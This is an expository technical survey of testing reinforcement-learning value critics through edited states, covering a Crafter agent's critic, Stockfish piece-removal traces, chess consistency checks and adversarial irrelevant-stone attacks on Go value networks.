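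Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on data about income and bail decisions, and ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rank correlations between counterfactual methods and attacks were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same type, and as low as 0.63 for methods of different types. One type searches through a generator to keep its results realistic. The counterfactual method and the attack of this type have identical objectives when they use the same generator, so adding a generator does not by itself turn an attack into an explanation.

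Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the same search can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. In this account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. For instance, a classifier that labels every image correctly has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example need only be close enough.

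Freiesleben also doubts that changing only meaningful features avoids a model's errors. A loan applicant who gets approved by claiming to own two more pets has exploited an error, even though the number of pets is a meaningful feature. Errors are more common with images because there are far more possible images than training examples. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to lie in a region the training data doesn't cover. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, likewise warn that changing pixels by following the gradient tends to produce adversarial examples. Searches of this kind on Atari agents have produced unrecognizable images.

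Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the procedures can return the same altered input, and Freiesleben uses the example of a perfect classifier to show that this input need not be misclassified. The two sides are partly answering different questions, so both can be right. Freiesleben's distinction is more useful for judging a critic because it depends on whether the model is right.

### Whether the true value moved

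Freiesleben concedes that the correct label is often hard to obtain or unknown. For a critic, however, rollouts can estimate the true value of any state from which the environment can run. A value counterfactual reflects a real difference in prospects to the extent that the true value changed with the estimate. If only the estimate changed, the edit works like an adversarial example.

Because values are continuous, the change in the estimate after a single edit can be partly a real change in value and partly critic error. If the estimate falls by 0.4 and the true value falls by 0.3, three quarters of the estimated drop is real and the rest is error. If the true value rises while the estimate falls, the critic has the direction wrong.

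A test for critic error has to check the query state as well as the edited state. Suppose the query state has a true value of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.7, and an irrelevant edit leaves the true value unchanged but lowers the estimate to 0.2. The critic is right about the edited state, so that state would not count as adversarial under Freiesleben's test. But the whole change of −0.5 comes from the critic's error on the query state.

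An edit that changes only the error still shows that the critic's estimate depends on the edited feature. Sometimes there is an understandable reason for this dependence. Freiesleben describes one theory of adversarial examples in which models rely on patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but that people don't use. A critic might learn that dark stone means diamonds are near, which could be true throughout ordinary play. Darkening the stone in an edited state would then raise the estimate without adding any diamonds. That result is useful to an analyst looking for flaws in the critic, but it is a wrong answer to the question of what would improve the agent's prospects.

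An edit that makes sense to a person can still exploit an error in the critic, as attacks on Go programs with meaningless extra stones show. Making sense to a person is therefore not a reliable test of an edit, though Browne and Swift's account might suggest that it is.

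## Changing named features of a symbolic state

An analyst can avoid the selection effect by choosing an edit before looking at any estimates. This is easiest when the state is a list of named features, such as the agent's health, the tools it carries and the type of each map tile. The analyst changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and reruns the critic.

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, used an early form of this procedure in software for training power-plant operators. The software had to explain the actions it recommended, so they needed to know which variable mattered most at that moment. For each variable, they tried its other possible values, left the remaining variables alone and recorded the largest change in the state's value. The variable with the largest change counted as the most relevant. In 30 sample states,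 the result generally agreed with an expert's choice.

The values came from a solved model of the plant. With a learned critic, the changes measured by the same procedure would also include the critic's errors. Taking the largest change also favours variables with many values to try.

### The Crafter agent

Naderi and colleagues applied the procedure to a learned critic. They used PPO to train an agent in Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). Each episode has a new map of 64 by 64 tiles, and the agent sees only the 9 by 7 tiles around it. The game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*).

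The agent observes a list of 1,345 numbers. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a software library that includes the game, these cover the local map, creatures, inventory and player status. They do not include the achievements already earned, and this agent has no memory, so the critic has no direct information about which rewards are still available.

Training ran for 100 billion steps, but Naderi and colleagues analysed the critic saved at 10 billion, when gains from further training had begun to shrink. They then had the agent from that checkpoint play 10,000 new episodes, a total of 9.4 million steps. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and the agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes.

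In one example, the value estimate generally fell as wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe were added in turn to an empty inventory. Tools are useful, but each achievement gives a reward only once, so a pickaxe in the inventory means that the agent has already collected the reward for making it.

### Expected orderings

A single example may be unrepresentative, so Naderi and colleagues turned each hypothesis into an expected ordering, a statement of which versions of a state should have higher values than others. The test has five steps:

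1. Select recorded states with a relevant property, such as a diamond in front of the agent.
2. Make the same set of edits to each state.
3. Use knowledge of the game to decide how the versions should rank.
4. Run the critic on every version.
5. Count a success only if all the required comparisons hold, then divide the successes by the number of states.

Only the order matters, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 1.

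The inventory test swapped the 12 inventory entries between the observations 20% and 80% of the way through each episode. In both observations, the late inventory had to give a lower value estimate than the early one. The diamond test used four versions of the state just before the agent first collected a diamond, one for each combination of having or lacking the diamond and the iron pickaxe. The version with both had to have the highest estimate. The iron test did the same with iron and a stone pickaxe, and the plant test compared a ripe plant with an unripe one.

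| Test | Requirement | States | Success rate | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory swap | Late inventory lowers both estimates | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Version with both is highest of four | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Version with both is highest of four | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | Ripe is higher than unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
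| Water | Visible water adds most when health and drink are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23.4% |
| Food | A visible cow adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23.4% |

The chance levels are the success rates expected from a critic whose estimates are random and independent. Such a critic would rank any given version first among four a quarter of the time. In the inventory test, it would get each of the two comparisons right half the time, and both right ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. The plant test has a single comparison, so its chance level is ½. In the water and food tests, the specified difference must be the largest of four and also above zero. It has a ¼ chance of being the largest, and the largest is above zero unless all four are negative, which has a probability of 1/16. The chance level for each of these tests is therefore ¼ × 15/16, or 23.4%.

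These criteria are easy to meet. The two inventory comparisons use the same pair of inventories, so a critic may well respond the same way to both. If it always did, the chance level would be 50%.

In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the version that should get the highest estimate is always the recorded state, and every other version is an edit. A critic that simply gave lower estimates to unfamiliar states would therefore score well, which is a more serious alternative explanation than a random critic. Useful controls would be adding the diamond or the pickaxe to states that lack it, and making edits that should not affect the value.

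The statistical uncertainty is small. For diamonds, the 95% interval runs from 94.9% to 96.3%. But the interval only accounts for which episodes were sampled, and they all come from one training run. A second run could produce a critic that behaves differently.

Naderi and colleagues also repeated the tests on critics saved earlier in training. The success rates were noisy before the agent had collected the relevant item and rose once the agent began to succeed. This fits the idea that the critic learned the ordering from reward, although a growing response to unfamiliar states could produce a similar curve.

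### Why two features have to vary together

Changing one feature at a time can miss an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The table gives made-up estimates from two critics for the four versions in the diamond test.

| Version | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Critic A adds 0.4 to its estimate for a diamond and 0.4 for a pickaxe, whatever else the state contains. Critic B adds 0.4 only when both are present, which is closer to the rule of the game. If the query state has both items, removing either one lowers both critics' estimates by 0.4, so an analyst can't tell the critics apart from single edits. If the query state has neither, adding one item leaves critic B's estimate unchanged, and the analyst might conclude that diamonds and pickaxes never affect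 it.

A factorial design, which tests every combination, solves the problem. The interaction is the effect of the diamond with a pickaxe minus its effect without one:

[V̂(both) − V̂(pickaxe only)] − [V̂(diamond only) − V̂(neither)].

This comes to 0 for critic A and 0.4 for critic B.

However, both critics would pass the diamond test, because each gives its highest estimate to the version with both items, so the 95.6% success rate doesn't establish an interaction by itself. The inventory results make one more likely. If a pickaxe lowers the estimate when there is no diamond and raises it when there is one, the critic can't simply be adding up separate effects. Naderi and colleagues expected an extra item to lower the estimate in this way, but they report only how often the full criterion held. They could have calculated the interaction from the four estimates they already had for every state.

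An agent that has lost its pickaxe but carries the materials for another could make a new one and then collect the diamond, and the critic might count a reward for both steps. They therefore excluded states where this was possible, which removed only 21 of 3,504 states from the diamond test but a third of the states from the iron test.

The water and food tests measure interactions. For water, Naderi and colleagues selected states with water in view, five steps before the agent's drink level rose. They made eight versions of each state by setting health to 2 or 9, setting the drink level to 0 or 9, and keeping or removing the water. They then calculated how much the water added to the estimate at each combination of health and drink level. The test required the water to add more when both were low than in the other three combinations. A critic that calculated its estimate as Critic A does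 would fail, because the water would add the same amount every time. The success rates of 82.3% and 83.2% are therefore better evidence of an interaction than the higher rate for diamonds.

Most of the failures involve health. In 98.5% of states, water at low health added more to the value estimate when the drink level was low than when it was full. With the drink level at zero, water added more at low health than at full health in only 85.6% of states. For food, the corresponding figures were 99.8% and 83.5%.

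In some of those failures, the expected ordering may be wrong. Suppose the agent's drink level is zero and its other needs are met. It will drink the visible water and recover fully, but would die of thirst without it. At health 2, the water turns a loss of two health points into a gain of seven, a difference of nine points. At health 9, it prevents a loss of nine points. Each point is worth 0.1, so the water adds 0.9 in health rewards in both cases before discounting. Whether the water adds more value at health 2 or at health 9 then depends on when the gains and losses arrive and on the achievements that an early death would prevent. Late in an episode, when few achievements remain, a critic that breaks the expected ordering could be right.

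### What to put in place of a diamond

Removing a feature usually means replacing it, because a map tile can't be empty. Naderi and colleagues replaced every visible diamond with stone. Stone blocks the agent's way just as a diamond does, but the agent can also mine and use it, so the replacement is not completely neutral, as they acknowledge. The iron test has the same problem.

Replacing water with grass changes more than removing a cow, which leaves the ground underneath as it was. The agent can walk across grass, and Hafner notes that cows and zombies live in grasslands. The measured effect of visible water is therefore the effect of having water instead of grass, including any food, danger or shortcut associated with grass.

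The simplest precaution is to try several replacements and report the range of results. If the estimate falls by a similar amount whether stone, coal or open path replaces the diamond, the choice of replacement matters little. Some replacements fit their surroundings better than others. When Matthews and colleagues altered maps to create new training levels, swapping any two tiles produced maps that looked very different from normal ones, while restricted swaps, such as stone for ore or grass for trees, produced more coherent ones.

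Another approach is to average over many replacements. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two ways to do this that are common in work on explaining predictions. The conditional method fills in the missing features with values that occur alongside the known ones, so a hidden tile deep in a mine would usually become stone, but it needs enough records of similar states. The marginal method ignores the known features, so it can create very strange states, such as one with a lake deep in the mine.

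Replacing a diamond with stone tests how the estimate would differ if the tile were stone, while averaging tests how much the estimate depends on knowing what the tile is. Beechey and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the total change among the features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could become known. If we treat an absent item in the earlier table as an unknown feature, the diamond adds 0 to critic B's estimate when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The pickaxe has the same Shapley value. A critic that always added 0.2 for each item would produce the same results, so Shapley values alone do not show that critic B raises its estimate only when both items are present.

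### Inventories that don't match the episode

The game's record of earned achievements is part of the full state but not of the critic's input, which makes the inventory swap ambiguous.

Suppose an analyst replaces the inventory in a late observation with an early, nearly empty one. If the game's record of rewards already earned stays the same, the agent has lost its tools and will earn nothing for making them again, so its prospects have probably worsened. If the edit also clears that record, the agent can earn many rewards again, so its prospects have probably improved. The observation is identical in both cases, so the critic has to give the same estimate, even though raising it is probably right only when the record is cleared.

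In ordinary play, an empty inventory usually means that most achievements are still ahead, so the critic can reasonably treat inventory as a sign of progress. The 89.1% success rate is good evidence that it does. Whether this is an error after a swap depends on which full state the edited observation represents, and anyone who runs the agent from that observation has to choose the full state.

Some swaps also create combinations that would rarely or never occur in play. None of the game's 17 actions discards a tool, so an agent that has dug into a mountain should still have a pickaxe. An advanced inventory in early surroundings is more plausible, because the agent can walk back to the grassland where it began. Swapping all 12 inventory entries together at least ensures that each inventory is one the agent held.

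### Low estimates before lava

Naderi and colleagues also found that 69.0% of unedited episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it had not. They report that entering lava in Craftax-Classic ends the episode without a negative reward, whereas an agent dying of thirst receives a reward of −0.1 for each health point it loses.

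Because of discounting, regaining a health point later doesn't fully make up for losing one now. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point immediately and regaining it 25 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁵, or about −0.02. An agent with no achievements left to earn can therefore do better by ending the episode.

This incentive may exist only in the rewritten game. Hafner lists lava among the ways that health reaches zero in the original, which would mean that entering lava at full health reduces the reward by 0.9.

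Just before the agent entered lava, the value estimate was negative in 71.8% of cases. Food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, and health was full in 57.2%. These figures fit the idea that the agent entered lava to avoid an approaching loss of health. But estimates stay near zero late in an episode anyway, and Naderi and colleagues do not report how often they are negative in other late states, so it is hard to tell how unusual 71.8% is. Some of the negative estimates may also be errors, because if the agent is almost certain to enter lava on its next step and will receive no reward for it, the true value under the policy is close to zero.

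They then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending episodes this way, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often. Although there was only one run for each agent, this is fairly strong evidence that the lack of a penalty for dying encouraged the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that low value estimates caused it, because the penalty changed the rewards that trained both the policy and the critic.

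### From an ordering to a rule

Naderi and colleagues based all the expected orderings on their knowledge of the game. They report no rollouts from edited states in the main text or the appendix, so a high success rate shows only that the critic's estimates match their expectations. Those expectations are hard to dispute for an adjacent diamond, since the agent went on to collect it from the recorded state. They are more open to question for the inventory swaps and for the effect of health on the value of water.

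A critic that recognizes large differences in value can still misjudge small ones. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) compared PPO critics' value estimates with complete simulated returns in a trading game. The critics could tell states with generally high returns from states with low ones, but could not reliably rank two similar actions from the same state.

Naderi and colleagues also conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it has learned how the environment works, but a critic could produce the same orderings without one. For example, a critic that added about 1 to its value estimate whenever a diamond tile and a pickaxe were both present would pass the diamond test without any information about what mining does to the map.

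Caution is also needed because environments with different rules can have identical values, as Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. In a maze whose only reward is at the goal, the value of a square under best play depends only on its distance from the goal. If two squares are equally far away, we cannot tell from their values which one a move leads to. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments with chance events, no single reward function provides enough information to recover the rules, even if we know the value of every action under every policy and discount factor.

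They also show that an environment's rules can be recovered from an agent's values if the agent learns to pursue enough different goals. In a simulated robot arm, four goals were enough to recover the arm's movements accurately, even though the value estimates were fairly poor. But their results do not cover partially observed environments or agents that do not learn a value for each action. Both exclusions apply to the Crafter agent, which also trained on only one reward function, so these results do not support the claim that its critic contains a world model.

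Further factorial edits could test whether the critic has learned more than a combination of two cues. For example, a second diamond earns no reward, so once the inventory contains a diamond, a visible one should stop raising the estimate. With a discount of 0.99, moving a diamond ten steps further away should also reduce its contribution by about a tenth. The published test covers only diamonds directly in front of the agent, a limitation that Naderi and colleagues note.

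They also acknowledge that their method has difficulty with abundant resources. Collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, so by the logic of the diamond test, the critic's estimate should be higher when the agent has a wood pickaxe and stone is nearby. It is typically lower. They attribute this to the inventory effect outweighing the small benefit of being able to mine something so common. The critic may overweight the inventory, or its estimates may be correct, because an agent without a wood pickaxe can normally still earn the reward for making one. Comparing the estimates with an expected ordering can't settle which, because the correct ordering is itself in question.

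## Searching board positions in chess and Go

Board games make it easier to check an expected ordering, because strong search programs can evaluate an edited position. In chess, the simplest edit is to remove a piece. The analyst then subtracts the value estimate without the piece from the estimate with it.

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, uses a search to look ahead through possible moves and a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. It also has a built-in trace that uses only the network. For every piece on the board except the kings, the trace removes the piece, runs the network, subtracts the new estimate from the original one and puts the piece back.

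Stockfish's network is a critic only in a loose sense. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, the project now trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The network's estimates therefore approximate Leela's evaluations rather than the results of Stockfish's own games.

### One position and 23 removals

Tomasz Sobczyk added the trace in June 2021. Sobczyk's description of the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), includes an example position with Black to move. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and Black has six pawns to White's five. The network's estimate is +1.54, an advantage to White of about one and a half pawns. The table gives seven of the 23 removals, with each new estimate calculated from the printed value.

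| Piece removed | Printed value | New estimate | Effect on the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, d8 | +12.4 | −10.9 | White is a queen down |
| Black queen, g6 | −5.04 | +6.58 | Black is a queen down |
| White pawn, e4 | +2.33 | −0.79 | Black's queen attacks an undefended rook |
| White pawn, f3 | +1.54 | 0.00 | White is another pawn down |
| Black pawn, e5 | +0.12 | +1.42 | Black's bishop on g7 has a longer diagonal |
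| Black bishop, e8 | −1.62 | +3.16 | Black is in check |
| Black pawn, h4 | +1.17 | +0.37 | Illegal: White is in check on Black's move |

Removing the e4 pawn flips the estimate from favouring White to favouring Black, and it is the only one of White's five pawns whose removal does so. This is probably because the pawn blocks the diagonal between Black's queen on g6 and White's undefended rook on b1, so without it Black can capture the rook immediately. The network's estimate moves in the right direction, but −0.79 is mild for a position where White is about to lose a rook. A search would find the capture and probably return a much lower value.

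The network rates Black's position 0.12 higher without the pawn on e5, so this pawn has the opposite sign from most of Black's pieces. The rating may be correct, since the pawn blocks Black's own bishop, but the difference is small enough to come from critic error.

Even the starting estimate is open to dispute. In 2021 Stockfish still included an older, hand-written evaluation formula, which scored the same position, with no pawn removed, at −1.00, an advantage to Black.

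### Before and after a search

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, apply the same subtraction to evaluations that include a search. They define the relative value of piece x in position P as

vₓ = E(P) − E(P∖x),

where E is the engine's evaluation and P∖x is the position without the piece. For E they used Stockfish 17 with a search depth of 20 half-moves, a half-move being one turn by one player. They calculated almost 24 million piece values from about 14,600 games, most of them between grandmasters.

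Every removal requires another search, so they trained a separate network to predict the values directly. A version given only the type, colour and square of a piece had an average error of 0.78 pawns on one set of games. Adding a summary of the whole board cut the error to 0.65. In one example, the better version valued a Black bishop on g7 at 4.53 pawns in one game, because White's pawns blocked its diagonal, and at 9.50 in another, because it was helping an attack.

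If E is the network alone, removing a piece shows how the critic responds to that piece, but if E includes a search, the result also reflects captures and checkmates several moves away. In the earlier example, removing the pawn on e4 lowers the network's evaluation for White by 2.33. With a search, the drop would probably be much larger. The difference would be evidence of critic error, although a search can also be wrong.

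*The REAL value of chess pieces*, a post on the chess site Lichess by the developer of a browser extension, describes a command that removes a piece and searches to the same depth with Stockfish 16.1. Some pieces score close to 100 pawns because the search finds that checkmate is unavoidable without them. A network that does not look ahead may give the same pieces ordinary values.

A search to depth 20 doesn't examine every sequence of 20 half-moves. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine discards most moves as unpromising, so it can miss some short checkmates until it searches much deeper. A surprising result from removing a piece may therefore disappear with a longer search.

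### Where removing a piece breaks down

The method can't measure the value of a king, since every legal position has a king of each colour. To learn how the estimate depends on a king's safety, an analyst has to move the king or change the pieces around it.

Removing other pieces can also make a position illegal, because a player can't end their turn in check. In the example, Black's pawn on h4 stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1. Without the pawn, White is in check although it is Black's turn. Stockfish's trace doesn't test for this, so it still prints a value for the pawn, +1.17. No legal game can continue from the position without the pawn, so that position has no true value to compare with the estimate.

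Search doesn't solve the problem. The Lichess post reports a nonsensical value for a bishop whose removal makes the position illegal, and Stockfish's documentation warns that illegal positions may crash the engine. Tang and colleagues skip such removals. About 1% of their values are missing, either for this reason or because Stockfish behaved inconsistently when running on several processor cores. These gaps may bias the results, because a piece that can't legally be removed always blocks an attack on a king. Tang and colleagues did not investigate whether they do.

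Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, repairs illegal positions by giving the other player the move. In the example, White would then be in check on White's own turn, which is legal. But the edit now changes both the pawn and the turn, and changing the turn alone may shift the value estimate a lot. Switching only the turn in the original position would measure that shift. If the position is still illegal after the switch, Spinnato assigns it a win probability of 0.5. This can make a piece look important only because removing it triggers the rule. If White's win probability is 0.95, any such removal appears to lower it by 0.45.

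Spinnato calculates Shapley values, so each piece's score is an average over many partly emptied boards. He points out that this score does not equal the change in evaluation from removing the piece in the actual position. The method can still uncover surprising dependencies. In one position where Black is winning, a White pawn on f4 scores in Black's favour because, without the pawn, White could deliver checkmate in several of the altered positions.

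A position can also be legal but unsuitable for the network. Removing the bishop on e8 leaves Black in check from White's queen. Stockfish's evaluation command normally gives no final evaluation when a player is in check, as a user found in the Lichess post *Are the peak main eval command lines solid or reproducible?*, but the trace still prints −1.62 for the bishop. Since Black must answer the check first, a short search would be more informative than the network alone.

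Unusual material balances cause a further problem. When Tang and colleagues divided the median value of each type of piece by that of a pawn, knights and bishops were close to their traditional values, but rooks were worth 3.77 pawns and queens 5.14, compared with the traditional 5 and 9. They suggest that this is because Stockfish now ties its evaluations to the chance of winning. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose, so losing more material changes that chance less.

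This effect can be strong. Under the formula Spinnato uses to convert pawns to win probabilities, losing five pawns' worth of material from an even position cuts the probability of winning from 50% to about 14%, a drop of 36 percentage points. Losing the same amount again cuts it to about 2.5%, a drop of only 11 points. A piece can therefore seem unimportant merely because its owner is already losing.

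The scale also affects what counts as a flip. Since late 2022, an evaluation of 1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 has meant an almost certain draw. An edit that moves the estimate from +0.1 to −0.1 changes which side is ahead, but the game is still likely to be a draw, so crossing 1.00 would be a more meaningful flip.

Removing a piece can change which part of the network produces the estimate. Stockfish's network has eight alternative sets of final layers and selects one by the number of pieces on the board. The example has 25 pieces, so every removal switches it to the set for 21 to 24 pieces. The trace shows the results of all eight sets for the unedited position. The set in use gives +1.54 and the next one down gives +1.60, so 0.06 of every change comes from the switch. That is negligible for a queen but half the printed value of the pawn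 on e5. During play, Stockfish also uses a second, smaller network when one side has much more material, but the trace always uses the larger one. The value the trace prints for a queen may therefore come from a network that the engine would not use in the edited position.

### Moving a piece or changing the turn

Moving a piece one square leaves the material unchanged, which avoids several of these problems. It also reduces the number of edits to search. In the example, 975 edits move one piece to any empty square, but at most 200 move it to an adjacent one, so there are fewer chances to pick out a critic error. Each resulting position must still be legal, and an analyst must update the castling rights, because a king or rook that has moved can no longer castle.

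Moving one piece by a square can test an explanation for why removing another piece changes the value estimate. If White's pawn on e4 matters mainly because it shields the rook on b1 from Black's queen on the same diagonal, removing the pawn should lower White's estimate less when the rook is on a1, off that diagonal. The test requires four estimates, with the rook on b1 and on a1, each with and without the pawn. If removing the pawn lowers White's estimate just as much when the rook is on a1, the network is probably responding to something else about the pawn.

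Changing whose turn it is, without moving any pieces, measures what the right to move is worth. In chess, the new position is illegal if the player who was originally to move is in check. The result is also easy to misread because many programs report the value for whichever player is about to move. A change from +0.3 for White to −0.3 for Black reflects only the change in point of view.

### Edits that should change nothing

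All the edits so far may change the true value, so the analyst still has to tell a real change from critic error. One solution is to use edits that should leave the true value unchanged. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes several that follow from the rules of chess. If the two players swap positions and everything else about the game, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. And if a player has only one legal move, making it should leave the evaluation unchanged.

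In these tests, Leela Chess Zero searched 400 positions per evaluation and scored each board from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When the players swapped positions, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of 400,000 cases. Rotating and reflecting 200,000 artificial positions without pawns produced differences that large in 0.6% of cases. Such positions are rare in master games, which may explain the higher rate, but this test also took the largest difference across several versions of each board, which gave it more chances to find a large difference.

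More search helped only gradually, with an eightfold increase cutting the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, as expected of a method that selects for them.

How often these failures occur depends heavily on the test conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, summarizes two earlier studies of Stockfish. One found that the engine evaluated mirrored positions inconsistently. The other reproduced these inconsistencies at a depth of 10 half-moves, but found the engine much more consistent in deeper searches and on positions from real games.

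These tests need no stronger evaluator, because the rules guarantee that the two values are equal. If the estimates differ, at least one must be wrong, although the test can't identify which, and even estimates that agree may both be wrong by the same amount. Very few edits of this kind exist, and none of them adds or removes a piece or stone. To test a wider range of edits, an analyst needs other evidence that the true value has stayed the same.

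### Adding irrelevant stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues obtained that evidence from a stronger evaluator. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A stone placed deep inside an area that one player already controls usually achieves nothing. Lan and colleagues added one or two such stones to positions from recorded games and looked for cases where a network's estimate changed drastically.

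The target was the network under test, and the examiner was a stronger evaluator, KataGo running 800 simulations. KataGo was the strongest of the four open-source programs in the study. A simulation is one step of a search that explores promising continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Both the target and the examiner output a win probability from 0 to 1 for the player to move.

Let V̂(s) be the target's estimate for the original position and Vₑ(s) the examiner's. An edited position s′ counted as a successful value attack if it met four conditions:

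1. The same player is to move, and the examiner's value barely changes: |Vₑ(s′) − Vₑ(s)| ≤ 0.1.
2. Each added stone is also irrelevant by itself, changing the examiner's value by at most 0.1.
3. The target is roughly right about the original: |V̂(s) − Vₑ(s)| ≤ 0.15.
4. The target is badly wrong about the edited position: |V̂(s′) − Vₑ(s′)| ≥ 0.5, or 0.7 in a stricter version.

The one-stone attack adds a stone and a pass, so the same player is still to move. The two-stone attack adds one stone of each colour. Without the second condition, a strong move for Black and an equally strong one for White could cancel out, making the pair look irrelevant. In the main Go experiments, Lan and colleagues also allowed new stones only in areas that the examiner's network confidently assigned to one player.

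The added stones might cause the examiner to miss the best move, so the researchers also made it evaluate the move it had chosen in the original position. If that move led to a better result, they used that result as Vₑ(s′). This can correct an estimate that is too pessimistic because the examiner missed a good move, but it can't correct one that is too optimistic.

### Searching backwards and filtering

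After Lan and colleagues removed unsuitable positions and stones, each game still had about 600,000 candidate edits on average. Running 800 simulations on each would have taken far too long, so they reduced the work in two ways.

Lan and colleagues worked backwards from the end of each game. If a stone would still gain territory near the end, the same area was probably open one move earlier, so the stone would probably have mattered then too. Once the search has found that a stone matters, it can usually skip that stone in earlier positions. They proved that this shortcut is valid under certain assumptions, including that the order of moves doesn't affect the position. These assumptions hold for most Go positions but not all, so the search may miss some edits.

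Second, they used the target's estimate to rule out most edits before running the examiner on them. Suppose an edit succeeds at the 0.5 threshold. The target's new estimate is then at least 0.5 from the examiner's value for the edited position, and that value is at most 0.1 from the examiner's value for the original. The target's new estimate must therefore be at least 0.4 from the examiner's original value:

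|V̂(s′) − Vₑ(s)| ≥ |V̂(s′) − Vₑ(s′)| − |Vₑ(s′) − Vₑ(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The examiner has to evaluate the original position only once, and the target's estimate takes a single pass through its network. Suppose the examiner gives the original position 0.7 and the target gives an edited position 0.35, a difference of 0.35. The search can discard the edit because, even if the examiner's value rose by 0.1, the largest change allowed, to 0.8, the target would be wrong by only 0.45.

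If the target's estimate is 0.25 instead, the difference is 0.45 and the edit needs checking. The edit succeeds if the examiner's new value is 0.78, because the target is then wrong by 0.53, but fails if the new value is 0.7, because an error of 0.45 is too small. The filter therefore never discards a successful edit, but some edits that pass it will fail.

The search eliminated more than 99% of edited positions. At the 0.5 threshold, an attack on KataGo's network needed an average of 6,152 estimates from the target but only 68 runs of the examiner. Lan and colleagues calculate that this was about 80 times faster than having the examiner check every edit.

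### How often the attack worked

They attacked the networks of four programs on 99 games, including games by earlier Go programs, human champions and other professionals. An attack succeeded on a game if the search found at least one suitable edit anywhere in it. The figures for two stones include games where one stone was enough.

| Network | One stone, threshold 0.5 | Up to two stones, threshold 0.5 | One stone, threshold 0.7 | Up to two stones, threshold 0.7 |
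|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 86% | 94% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 65% | 87% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An error of 0.5 or more means that the target and the examiner disagree about who is winning. With two stones and an error threshold of 0.9, the attack still succeeded against KataGo's network in 62% of games.

The search tried thousands of edits and needed only one to mislead KataGo. These percentages therefore show that severe errors exist in almost every game, but a randomly chosen irrelevant stone would mislead the network far less than 99% of the time.

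A stronger program did not necessarily have a more reliable value network. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both ran 800 simulations, but KataGo's value network was easier to mislead. A program can still play well if its games rarely reach the positions that mislead its value network, or if its search corrects the errors.

Search offered some protection. Lan and colleagues also attacked KataGo's value after a search, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself and a threshold of 0.5. With 25 simulations, attacks using up to two stones succeeded in 89% of games. With 50, they succeeded in 58% (11 of 19). Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for that second rate runs from about 36% to 77%, so the decline is clearer than the exact rate.

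Three amateur players then reviewed 100 examples chosen at random from all the experiments. They confirmed after brief thought that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. This supports the examiner's judgement that the stones made no difference, although the sample also included attacks on the program's choice of move.

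Many Go networks take recent moves as input along with the current board. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, receives the last eight positions. An added stone therefore changes both the board and the recent history, and either could cause the error. Lan and colleagues found that programs relied too heavily on the last move when choosing a move. Averaging the network's output over two move orders reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's choice of move from 84% to 58%. A similar test of the value estimate would show how much of its error comes from the history.

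### What the examiner can and can't establish

The attack isolates critic error because, by the examiner's estimate, the true value stays nearly constant. At the 0.5 threshold, the target's error is at most 0.15 before the edit and at least 0.5 after it, so it increases by at least 0.35. The examiner's estimate changes by at most 0.1.

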